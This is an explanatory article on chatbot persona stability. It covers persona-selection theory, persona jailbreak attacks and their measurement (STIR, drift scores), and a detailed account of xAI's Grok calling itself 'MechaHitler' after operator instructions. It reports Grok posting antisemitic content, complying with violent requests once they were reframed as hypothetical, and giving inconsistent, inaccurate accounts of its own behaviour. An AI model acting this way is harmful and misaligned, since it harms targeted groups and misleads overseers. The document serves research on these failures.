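# How stable chatbot personas are under adversarial and provocative instructions

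## What a chatbot's persona is and what counts as stable

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and similar products run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. A chatbot's persona is the character that users meet, including its name, how it describes itself, its manner and the requests it declines. The developer shapes this persona through training and written instructions, but neither fixes it completely. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) recounts that after Microsoft built a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported that the friendly search assistant had threatened them with blackmail and declared its love. Research on persona stability examines how far, and under what pressure, a chatbot departs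 from the character its developer intended.

### From predicted text to a default character

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, and punctuation marks) and computes a probability for each possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the step. The model's context is all the text it receives before it answers.

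In the first phase, pre-training, the developer adjusts the network until its predictions fit a corpus full of novels, screenplays, interviews and forum threads. The network needs some model of the people in such text to predict it well. To continue a forum quarrel well, for example, it has to keep track of who is speaking and what that person would plausibly write next. The resulting network, called a base model, can therefore continue the speech of many characters, none of whom is the default.

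The simplest way to make a base model act as a chatbot is to give it a script. The developer opens the context with a short description of a helpful assistant, adds some sample dialogue, and leaves the assistant's next line blank. The most plausible continuation is then something a helpful assistant would say. Early work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used fourteen sample conversations. Commercial developers go further and change the network itself in post-training. They run the model on many dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer. Afterwards, the assistant appears without a script as the default persona, the character the model shows when nobody asks it to be anyone else.

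Companies that build products on a model, called operators, then add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. A system prompt may only adjust the default persona slightly, with a new name or a request for short answers, or it may give the model an assigned persona, such as a pirate or a stern tutor. In both cases, the system prompt affects the model through its context and doesn't change the network's weights.

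The default persona seems to remain a reference point even while the model plays another character. For *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, summarise news articles in 22 assigned personas ranging from librarian to dragon. He then asked the model, in each persona and in its default one, whether it had written a given summary. As the default assistant, it answered yes with a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. For personas far from the default, the answer depended on how uncertain the model was about each next word when it read the text in that persona, compared with when it read the same text as the assistant. None of the other characters G. tried as the point of comparison worked as well overall. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but it fits the idea that post-training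 gives a model a base persona from which it plays the others.

### Role-play and persona selection

Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as a role-player, more like an improviser than a stage actor who has studied one part in advance. The language model maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, and narrows that range as the conversation continues. Their example is the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, has it reveal the answer, and then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. It had not chosen an object at the start, and on this account it never fully settles on a character.

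This view has two consequences for stability. First, the opening instructions can describe the character only briefly, so the conversation keeps adding to that description and can overwrite it, which lets a user "deliberately or unwittingly" coax the chatbot into another role. Second, the model has no true character underneath the persona, so someone who gets abuse out of a polite chatbot has shown only that the model can also produce an abusive character. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, though, and said it was unclear how far their view holds after post-training.

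Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, carry the idea over to post-trained models. All three work at Anthropic, and they claim no originality for it. Pre-training, in their account, leaves the model with a spread of hypotheses about what the assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each post-training example, an input x with a reply y, then counts as evidence. Hypotheses under which the assistant would have answered y gain weight and the others lose it. In the notation of probability theory this amounts to

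P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h),

where h is one hypothesis about the assistant's character. The formula is an idealisation, and Marks and colleagues think that a strict reading of training as this kind of updating goes somewhat too far.

Post-training still leaves a distribution over possible personas, which is what matters most for stability. According to the formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model*, post-training does not produce one coherent persona that holds across all contexts, because whatever the model reads at run time keeps shifting the weights among the remaining hypotheses about the persona. For example, a context full of examples of an assistant obeying every request is strong evidence that this assistant obeys every request. A model can also drop out of character. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a message containing only a template placeholder, it continued the text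 with a Python script, as if there were no assistant in it.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that how much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona explains is an open question. The views they describe range from the "shoggoth", an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off, to a neutral simulation engine with no aims of its own. Some of their evidence counts against a purely neutral engine. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decided between a task the model favours and a harmful one, and had it complete the message. It wrote the outcome that led to the favoured task 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the harmful one 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, the base model stayed near even odds. So the assistant's preferences affect what the model writes even when it is writing the user's words. In an interview with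 Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, guessed that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models does work through personas. He named reward hacking, where a model games its training objective, as a possible exception.

### Is there anything there to be stable?

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's character exists. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the companion who seems present throughout a conversation is an illusion, because each reply is a separate processing event. One reply may be processed in a data centre in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, and only the transcript connects them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character arises in the conversation itself, between user and model. They consider it real if ascribing beliefs and desires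 to it predicts the conversation better than any description of the hardware could. They argue only that this view is plausible, and leave open whether the theory of mind behind it is correct. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, more cautiously describes "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and are tied to the thread of a conversation.

Research on stability doesn't need to settle this, because a pattern of output can stay the same or change whether or not anyone is behind it. A harder problem for this research is that the parts of the pattern may not be consistent with each other. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave personality questionnaires to twelve post-trained models, then tested their behaviour on tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Most of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and the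 rest included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction that human psychology would predict, where chance gives 50%. Prompting the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness (a coefficient of 3.95) but barely changed their tendency to give in to a user's opinion (0.03, indistinguishable from zero). The largest models did somewhat better, and one of them, Qwen3 235B, clearly beat chance, so the finding may weaken for systems stronger than those of 2025. It is still a good reason not to treat "the persona" as one quantity.

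### Four things that can change

Four features of a chatbot's persona are worth distinguishing. Self-description is what the chatbot tells people about itself, including its name, its maker and whether it is a machine. Tone is its manner, from formal to crude. Expressed values are what it endorses or condemns in words. Willingness to do harm is what it will actually help with or carry out when somebody could get hurt.

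Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to read his girlfriend's messages without her noticing. It replies, "I can't help with reading someone's messages without her consent. If something is worrying you, I can help you think about how to raise it." The user tells it to drop the customer-service voice and talk like a grumpy barman, then asks again. Now it replies, "Nope. Her phone, her business. Ask her yourself, and if you can't find the words, pull up a stool and we'll find some." The chatbot's tone has changed but its values have not, so a researcher would record a large shift by scoring only politeness and none by scoring only refusals.

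Real models show the same split. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models to take on eleven different characters. The paper shows how several versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about where to buy steroids. All of them declined, but the sarcastic version mocked the user's bodybuilding ambitions and the poetic one talked of rivers carving stone.

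A chatbot's self-description can also become false on its own, without any malice. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The gap between expressed values and willingness to do harm matters most once a chatbot can send email or move money. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a defrauded user would take little comfort in knowing the agent had only been playing a role.

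### Requested role-play, lost personas and attacks

A chatbot that talks like a pirate at the user's request still has its persona, because a helpful assistant goes along with such requests. It should be able to stop when the user asks or when the game turns harmful. A model loses its persona when it moves away from its character without being asked, or when it was asked only to change its voice and its values changed too. The line is not always sharp in practice. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies to role-play instructions into three groups: the model fully assumes the role and never mentions being an AI, it takes on some of the role while still identifying as an AI, or it does not play the role. Fully assuming the role is a success if the user wanted a villain for a novel, but a failure if the operator wanted a help desk for a bank.

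Some evidence suggests that the difference goes deeper than wording. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to test whether it represented the figure's outdated beliefs as true. With a system prompt alone, the model answered every identity question in character, but its internal sorting of true from false changed little. Even further training on in-character answers moved the outdated beliefs by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In a version of the model with emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad data, falsehoods on themes such as the denial of historical atrocities moved by 0.28. When challenged, that version stood by false claims 56%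 of the time, against 14% for the model trained on in-character answers. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that the probes may track something like plausibility instead of belief. Deliberate character training can evidently also go deeper than role-play, since models that had gone through Maiya and colleagues' character training defended their period beliefs about as often as the misaligned one defended its false claims (62% on Llama), though with a much smaller internal shift.

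A persona attack is input meant to make a model abandon its persona for another. Ordinary provocation lacks that aim, as when a customer swears at the help desk or a teenager asks the chatbot whether it secretly hates its job. Both can cause the same failure, and the transcript alone may not show which one did, but they need different tests. An attacker searches for whatever works and tries again after each refusal, so tests of attacks should measure the worst case. For provocation, the tests should measure how often the model drops its persona across the rude, sad or teasing messages that real users send.

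### Stability is not good behaviour

A persona is stable in one of the four features under one kind of pressure if that feature stays within its intended range while the pressure lasts. The character doesn't have to be a good one. One of the eleven characters that Maiya and colleagues trained is a saboteur that hides malice in apparently helpful advice, and it would count as stable if it kept sabotaging despite every attempt to persuade it to stop. Some measures also ignore whether the character is good. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) includes instructions for a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) to rate how strongly an answer expresses a given persona on a scale from 0 to 4, "independently of whether the behavior is desirable". Lu and colleagues accordingly treat constructing a persona and stabilising it as two separate jobs.

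A stable persona can still vary in tone. Operators usually want a chatbot to adapt its tone to the situation while its description of itself stays consistent and its willingness to do harm stays low. A chatbot that used the same tone with a bereaved customer as with a joking one would do its job worse and be no safer.

### Where a persona can be moved

Pressure on a persona can come from several sources. Operators can rewrite the system prompt, where a few lines affect every user at once. Such instructions played a part when xAI's chatbot Grok, for a short time, sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic's *Persona vectors* cites this episode as an example of a personality going wrong. Users can ask the chatbot to play another character, or they can argue with it, flatter it or insult it. The chatbot may also retrieve text that neither operators nor users wrote, such as a web page or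 a social media post, and this text can add instructions or a different tone to the same context. A conversation's length also matters, regardless of what any one message contains, because the model rereads its earlier replies each time it responds, and the developer's short description of the persona becomes a shrinking share of the text it reads.

Starting a new conversation clears the context and restores the default persona. Fine-tuning, however, can make a shifted persona the default for the next user, because it changes the model's weights by training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen data set.

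## How operator instructions led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler"

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023. People can talk to it privately or get a public reply by tagging @grok in a post on X, Musk's social network. For 16 hours in July 2025, the public version ran on instructions that xAI had earlier discarded, and it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later published the instructions and said which lines had caused the behavior, so outsiders can see how an operator's wording changed a persona in live use. But almost all of this account comes from xAI itself, and it doesn't explain every reply.

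### From the announcement to the apology

On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. xAI then changed Grok's instructions twice within two days. It made one change publicly and said it had made the other by mistake.

According to The Verge's report *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, xAI added lines to Grok's published system prompt on Sunday 6 July at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time. In them, xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) dates the edit to Monday instead, citing Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI.

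xAI made the mistaken change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when it updated code that prepares Grok's input before the language model reads it. According to the company's later statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces in part, the update brought back "deprecated" instructions on how Grok should interpret posts on X. Users couldn't see these instructions because they weren't in the published prompt.

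It was then eight in the morning in Poland, and Polish users noticed first. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction of the episode, compares two of Grok's replies on Polish politics. On Monday 7 July, Grok gave some facts in a neutral tone and ignored a provocation, but on Tuesday 8 July it joined in a crude insult against a politician.

The thread that made the episode famous began at about 8 a.m. Pacific time. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had posted gleefully about children who died when floods hit a summer camp in Texas. A user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot. Grok named Steinberg, condemned the post as hate and added a remark about her surname, "Every damn time, as they say", which alludes to a meme about Jewish names. When several users asked what the remark meant, Grok explained the meme and defended it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive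 things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that one user then asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem and Grok chose Hitler, and that when another asked why, it described camps and the removal of rights.

More users joined in to see what else they could get Grok to write. By the afternoon it was calling itself MechaHitler, after a version of Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, just over 16 hours after the update. Around the same time, a post from the Grok account condemned "Nazism and Hitler unequivocally" and blamed an earlier version of the model.

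On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and that evening xAI launched Grok 4, whose release it had planned before the incident. The apology and the explanation came on the night of 11 to 12 July. Engadget dates them to late Friday, and Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, to early Saturday.

### The three lines that xAI blamed

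The revived instructions described Grok as a "maximally based" AI ("based" is internet slang for saying unpopular things without apology) that doesn't defer to mainstream authority. To find out which parts had done the damage, xAI ran what it called ablations and experiments. In an ablation, a researcher removes one component at a time, here a line of text, and checks whether the behaviour changes. The company named three lines:

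- Grok should "tell it like it is" and have no fear of offending the politically correct.
- Grok should take in a post's "tone, context and language" and let its reply reflect them.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

xAI also listed three effects, but it ascribed them to the lines as a group and tied only one of them to a particular line. The first effect was that Grok sometimes ignored its "core values" so as to make a reply engaging, which corresponds most closely to the line about human, engaging replies. The second was that Grok reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought out in it, including hate speech in the same thread. The third effect xAI put down to the order to follow a post's tone and context. Because of this order, the company wrote, Grok gave priority to staying in keeping with the earlier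 posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

That leaves the line about offending people with no effect of its own, though it presumably removed a reason to hold back. The public line of 6 July concerned "politically incorrect" claims, and an operator can require evidence before the chatbot makes them. That requirement wouldn't limit a willingness to offend, which is an attitude toward people rather than a kind of content.

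xAI's statement contains no numbers. It doesn't give the number of threads the company replayed, how often Grok produced hateful replies with all the lines in place, or how far the rate fell when each line came out. It is also silent on whether any of the three would have been enough alone. The lines may have done their damage only in combination, since an order to match the tone of a thread does little harm if the chatbot is also careful not to offend.

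### From a hostile thread to a hostile name

When a user tagged Grok, its context included the post and the thread above it. A chatbot normally responds to an angry post without copying its style. Once xAI's code added the instruction to reflect the post's tone and language, Grok also used the post as an example to imitate.

This mattered largely because tone and content can't always be separated. A chatbot can refuse a request in a grumpy barman's voice without changing the substance of the refusal. But the phrase "Every damn time" amuses the people who use it because it blames Jews, so a chatbot can't copy its sneering tone without repeating the accusation.

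The other instructions probably had a similar effect, although xAI didn't explain how. Grok was told to reply "just like a human", so it couldn't easily begin by saying that it was an AI with no view on the matter. It was also told not to repeat the thread, which meant it had to add something, and in an angry thread the easiest thing to add is a stronger claim.

Users then asked Grok what it had meant by the remark about the surname, so the model had to continue a thread in which its own character had just made an antisemitic joke. The day after the posts, before xAI had explained anything, the blogger thezvi guessed in *No, Grok, No* that a model that has produced such text goes on to predict what else the author of such text would write.

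The persona-selection account of Marks and colleagues offers a way to put this in symbols. Let h₁ be the hypothesis that the speaker is a hostile poster, let h₂ be the hypothesis that it is the default assistant, and let r₁ … rₙ be the speaker's replies so far. If each reply counts as a separate piece of evidence, then

P(h₁ | r₁ … rₙ) / P(h₂ | r₁ … rₙ) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × ∏ᵢ [P(rᵢ | h₁) / P(rᵢ | h₂)].

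Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hostile poster starts out 10,000 times less likely than the assistant, and that a hostile reply is 20 times as likely to come from the poster as from an assistant told to match the thread's tone. The odds in favor of the poster are then 0.8 to 1 after three such replies and 16 to 1 after four. On this picture, the instruction to match the tone matters most at the beginning, because it leads the assistant to write a first hostile reply that it would not otherwise have written.

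Grok was less consistent than the calculation implies. 80,000 Hours notes that early in the day it would praise Hitler when baited, then call him a genocidal monster when someone followed up. The same instruction may explain this too, since a shocked question has a different tone from a gleeful one. These reversals also suggest that the default persona remained.

80,000 Hours traces the name to a user who brought up the video game in a thread that has since disappeared. In a screenshot that thezvi discusses, Grok seems to have had to choose between "MechaHitler" and an antisemitic nickname. He concedes that saying Grok *proclaimed* itself MechaHitler is a bit of a stretch, but only a bit, because Grok embellished the choice with praise for the character's efficiency. In another post, it accepted a follower's "fealty" under that name. So the self-description was the last feature to change,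 and Grok's replies in the thread already suited the name when it was offered.

How the name spread from one thread to others is less clear. Users could have typed it again. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok's live access to X also played a part. On this account, the most scandalous posts spread furthest, so a chatbot that looked up what was trending would have found its own worst replies. Nobody outside xAI has confirmed that this happened on 8 July.

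All these examples were heavily selected, since thousands of people could prompt Grok as often as they liked and shared only the replies that shocked. Messages to Grok can also contain invisible instructions, as thezvi points out, so a screenshot may not show the whole prompt. The share of that day's replies that were hateful is unknown. Even at the worst point, Grok didn't produce propaganda on every subject, and thezvi found that it still blamed the Trump administration's cuts to the weather service for deaths.

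### Was the underlying model involved?

xAI maintained that the fault lay in the instructions and that the language model had nothing to do with it, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. Some of the evidence supports the company. By all the reports that thezvi had seen, Grok behaved normally in private chats while the public version was praising Hitler. If The Verge's date is right, the public "politically incorrect" line had also been in force for about 31 hours before the hidden update, and the neutral Polish reply falls within that time. When Grok returned to X without the revived lines, it turned down users who wanted MechaHitler back.

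xAI's ablations, which removed lines from the prompt, are good evidence that those lines set off the behaviour. They don't rule out the model as a contributing cause, because they can't show what another model would have done with the same lines. Giving the full set of instructions and the original threads to several models, including earlier versions of Grok, would settle the matter. Nobody outside xAI appears to have published such a test or a repeat of the ablations. Anyone who tried would need the exact version of Grok that was running that day, as well as posts that X has deleted.

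It is not certain which version of Grok was running. Czopek calls it Grok 3, but 80,000 Hours thinks there is decent evidence that xAI had quietly deployed a newer reasoning model over the holiday weekend, which would fit Musk's announcement of 4 July. If so, the model and its instructions changed within days of each other, which would weaken any comparison of Grok's behaviour before and after the new instructions.

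A bigger problem for xAI is that Grok posted some antisemitic replies without any prompting, according to Engadget. In the Steinberg thread, as CBS News quotes it, Grok itself brought up the surname. The historian Angus Johnston made the same objection on Bluesky, calling xAI's explanation easy to disprove. He wrote that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok started the antisemitism in a thread with no earlier bigoted posts and kept to it while several users objected.

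The order to match a thread's tone can explain Grok's hostility, since the screenshot contained a cruel post about dead children. It is harder to explain why Grok targeted the author's Jewish-sounding name, when somebody angry about the post might attack the author herself, her politics or the platform. That association must have come from outside the thread. It most likely came from training, because the meme is common under posts of this kind on X, and Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from X posts. A search result or a hidden instruction in the message could also have supplied it.

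Some biased replies may predate the hidden update. Thezvi quotes an exchange in which Grok agreed that a particular group dominates Hollywood and named Jewish executives, still with the excuse that critics held this view. He places the exchange before the worst posts but gives no date. If Grok wrote it before 11 p.m. on Monday, the revived lines can't have been the cause. Another possible cause is a different edit to the public prompt. Wyatt Walls, whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that a few days earlier xAI had removed lines telling Grok to be careful with X posts and web results.

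Musk's two explanations are hard to reconcile with his company's. When he said Grok was "too compliant" and too eager to please, he was blaming a disposition, which a model gets mostly from training. That description fits some of the worst material. When users asked for violent sexual posts about a left-wing commentator, Grok first refused, then complied after they presented the request as hypothetical. But the description doesn't fit the Steinberg thread well, because a chatbot that was merely compliant would have dropped the subject once people objected.

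On 12 July, the day of the apology, Musk wrote in a post that Maginative reproduces that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model ...". The foundation model is the network that training produces, so the company's owner was blaming the part that its statement had ruled out. He was talking about the general difficulty of getting the political character he wanted, not only about the 16 hours, but his post is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the model was irrelevant.

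A person who had worked closely with Grok models gave a third account to the news site The Information. According to Futurism's summary, the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but the new version on X seemed to lack basic controls that developers usually add after pre-training. If this anonymous, second-hand account is correct, the weakness lay in post-training.

Thezvi was confident that the public line would not have produced similar behavior in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He didn't report a test, and he wrote before xAI disclosed the other lines, so his argument doesn't cover them. The general point still applies to them, though, because operators often give chatbots rude or informal voices, and a well-trained model is supposed to keep its values when it adopts one. Most plausibly, the instructions caused the change on 8 July, and Grok's training determined how far it went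 and whom it attacked. The public doesn't know how much Grok's training pushed it in that direction. Musk had asked X users in June for "politically incorrect" facts to train it on, and The Decoder notes that xAI has disclosed little about its training data.

Grok's own explanations can't establish what caused the posts, because a language model has no access to the company's change records unless someone puts them in its context. While the posts were still going out, Grok wrote that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters". The Forward quotes this answer but warns that it may be only the chatbot's inference about what a correct answer would look like. Within hours, the account attributed the posts to an earlier model version. In the following days, according to The Intercept (2025), Grok denied that the incident had ever happened, and after the apology it cited a bug in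 old code. This last explanation repeated what xAI had by then announced.

The repair did not end the problem. xAI deleted the revived lines but kept a form of the public one, which in the version The Decoder quotes allows politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supports them. In November 2025, four months after xAI removed the instructions it had blamed, Grok wrote a post in French questioning whether mass murder took place in the gas chambers of Auschwitz. It later corrected itself. French prosecutors added the post to a case they were already pursuing against X, according to Інше ТВ's *У Франції розслідують заперечення Голокосту чат-ботом Ілона Маска* (2025), a Ukrainian news report. The cause of the post is not known.

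### Two earlier cases and the causes their makers named

Many X users called the episode "Tay 2.0", after a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 on Twitter, as X was then called. Tay was meant to talk like a teenage girl and learn from its conversations. Less than 24 hours after the launch, users had baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Microsoft withdrew Tay, apologised, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a weakness in the chatbot.

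Tay and Grok both picked up the language of hostile users in public, but their companies gave different explanations. Microsoft blamed the people who wrote to Tay. According to xAI, the cause was its own instructions, which had made Grok treat ordinary hostility on X as an example to follow. On that account, nobody needed to plan an attack, although many users exploited Grok's behavior once they had seen it.

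The other precedent came from Grok itself in May 2025, when it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. (There is no evidence that such a genocide is taking place.) xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It didn't say who had made the change, and VentureBeat found the explanation vague about the technical details too. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from editing them without review. Neither measure stopped the July update, because the instructions came in through other code.

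The May change was also simpler. Grok was instructed to say a particular thing, and it did so whatever the thread was about. Asked whether a pitcher's reported salary was accurate, Grok answered with a balanced-sounding paragraph on South African farm attacks and didn't mention baseball. Its manner and its description of itself didn't change. The July instructions covered only style and attitude and included nothing about Jews or Hitler. What Grok said depended on who was talking to it, which makes such a change much harder to test before release. xAI says it tests the whole system before connecting a new model to X, but a tester who tried the July instructions on friendly questions might have seen nothing worse than a cheeky tone.

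### The surname of Grok 4

Within a week, Grok used the name again in answer to a neutral question. Willison (2025) quotes a statement of 15 July in which xAI described the fault. xAI said that Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet. It found the viral posts and jokes that called Grok MechaHitler, and gave its surname as Hitler.

This happened without the revived instructions or a hostile user. Screenshots of the first incident had led to jokes and news reports, and all of these were now among the most prominent texts on the web about who Grok was. For most questions, search results help a chatbot by supplying facts that its training lacks. When the question is about the chatbot's own character, the results consist largely of what other people have written about it, and the most widely shared of that material describes its worst behavior. Whatever the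 model then says about itself can also go viral and turn up in later searches. Replacing the model with Grok 4 didn't fix this, because the product kept the name Grok, which people on the web still associated with Hitler.

The same statement described a related fault. When asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was a product of xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said on the topic. In both cases, the developer had left part of the persona undefined, and the model filled it in from the most readily available source.

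xAI again made the repair in the system prompt. One new line asked for "independent analysis" that doesn't rest on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Another told the model that, for questions about its identity, behaviour or preferences, it can't trust third-party sources on the web or X. It should "represent the identity you already know" and avoid searching in such cases. This works only as far as training has given the model an identity to represent, and the surname question had exposed a point on which it had none. Willison notes that xAI later extended the instruction against searching with three more words, "even when asked".

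## How persona stability is measured

To measure a change like Grok's, researchers must decide what to ask the model, how to score its replies, and what to compare the scores with. Research groups have made these choices very differently, and a persona that looks stable on one measure can look unstable on another.

### Questionnaires before and after an attack

Early work borrowed personality tests from psychology. Most of these tests describe a person by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and irritability). Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, show a model one statement at a time and have it pick one of five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". For "Love to daydream", which counts toward openness, "very accurate" earns 5 points and "very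 inaccurate" earns 1. "Do not like poetry" counts against openness, so the researchers reverse the points. The score for each trait, from 1 to 5, is the average over all statements about it.

To test an attack, they give the model a persona in the system prompt and run the questionnaire. They then insert the attacker's text as a user message and run the questionnaire again. Their measure, the Successful Trait Influence Rate or STIR, compares the two sets of scores:

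STIR = 100 / (4 × |T|) × Σ max(0, dᵢ × (afterᵢ − beforeᵢ))

The sum runs over T, the set of traits the attacker wants to change, and |T| is the number of traits in that set. The intended direction dᵢ is +1 if the attacker wants to raise trait i and −1 if they want to lower it. The 4 is the largest possible change on a scale from 1 to 5.

Suppose an operator sets up a cheerful tutor, and an attacker tries to make it less extraverted, less agreeable and more neurotic. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

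| Trait | Intended direction | Before | After | Direction × change | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Agreeableness | −1 | 4.8 | 5.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Neuroticism | +1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The counted movements add up to 3.6, and 100/12 × 3.6 gives a STIR of 30%. The tutor also became slightly more agreeable, the opposite of what the attacker wanted, but movement in that direction counts as zero. A STIR of 0% can therefore mean that nothing changed or that every trait moved opposite to the attacker's aim.

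The attacker could have scored at most 90% with this tutor, because moving all three traits to the opposite end of the scale would have shifted them by 3.6, 3.8 and 3.4 points. A score of 100% requires every targeted trait to start at one end of the scale and finish at the other. For a chatbot that starts at 3 on every trait, the maximum is 50%, so comparing two chatbots means little without their starting scores.

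Because movement in the wrong direction counts as zero, random variation raises STIR. If each trait score shifts by 0.2 points, up or down with equal chance, STIR averages 2.5% without any attack. When Sandhan and colleagues filled the context with unrelated code, legal phrases and gibberish, they measured baseline STIR values between 0% and about 7% across eight models and three questionnaires. A difference of a few points between two attacks is therefore weak evidence that one is stronger.

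STIR also excludes traits that the attacker didn't target, although these often change too. When Sandhan and colleagues targeted only extraversion, openness also changed, and the two were strongly correlated (0.94, compared with 0.43 in studies of people). The models may be answering from one overall impression of a pleasant or unpleasant character, in which case five trait scores provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

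The option a chatbot chooses on a questionnaire also doesn't show how it would treat a customer. For a more realistic test, the same researchers wrote 30 to 45 scenarios from tutoring, mental health care and customer support, and had human raters and GPT-5 score the models' free-text replies. Their attack had reached between 79% and 96% on a standard 44-item questionnaire for the four models in this test, but it reached at most 30% in the scenarios. The attack text resembled a completed questionnaire, so part of its larger effect on the questionnaire may have come from models continuing a pattern of answers.

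### Probing a copy of the conversation

STIR needs an attacker with a goal, which an ordinary conversation lacks. Interrupting a conversation to ask the model about itself also adds text to the context, which may change what follows. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by working on copies of long programming sessions. They copy the context at a chosen step, add one question, record the answer, and discard the copy. The original session never contains the question, so they can test it at 12 points without one measurement affecting the next.

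The study uses 25 questions about the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationships and view of itself as a programmer. The model first gets a short request to set the coding task aside for one unrelated question. The main analysis uses only the five questions about the model as a programmer. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). It is given the question and answer but not their source.

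A long context can change a model's answers whatever the text is about. Ding and colleagues therefore ask the same questions after meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the real session. The drift gap is the difference:

drift gap = average over questions of (score after filler − score after real session)

When asked for its favourite programming language after the filler, one model said it had no preference and scored 3. After the real session it chose Python and scored 0, so the gap on that question was 3. If its scores on the other four questions had been the same in both settings, the average gap would have been 0.6.

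The subtraction removes a model's constant habits. For example, a chatbot whose developer wants it to have opinions would name Python after the filler too, so its gap would be zero. The comparison with filler can't show which part of a real session matters. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects moved the answers about as much as the original did, so Ding and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any one session's history. They also don't test whether reading some 30,000 characters of nonsense makes a model more guarded than usual, which would widen the gap even if the real session had no effect.

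The drift gap mainly covers self-description and tone. A model that writes that it loves Python moves down the scale, but its score doesn't measure what it would help someone do.

### Distance between early and late answers

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, score drift without a judge. They study simulated dialogues in which one language model plays a client with an assigned persona, such as an 18-year-old student with a problem, and another model responds. Before the dialogue starts, they ask the client about its concerns, emotions and motivations, and they repeat the questions as the dialogue goes on. An embedding model then converts each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to point in similar directions. With E(A₀) for the vector of the first answer and E(Aₜ) for that of the answer at turn t, the drift is

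drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, which gives a drift of 0.2. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

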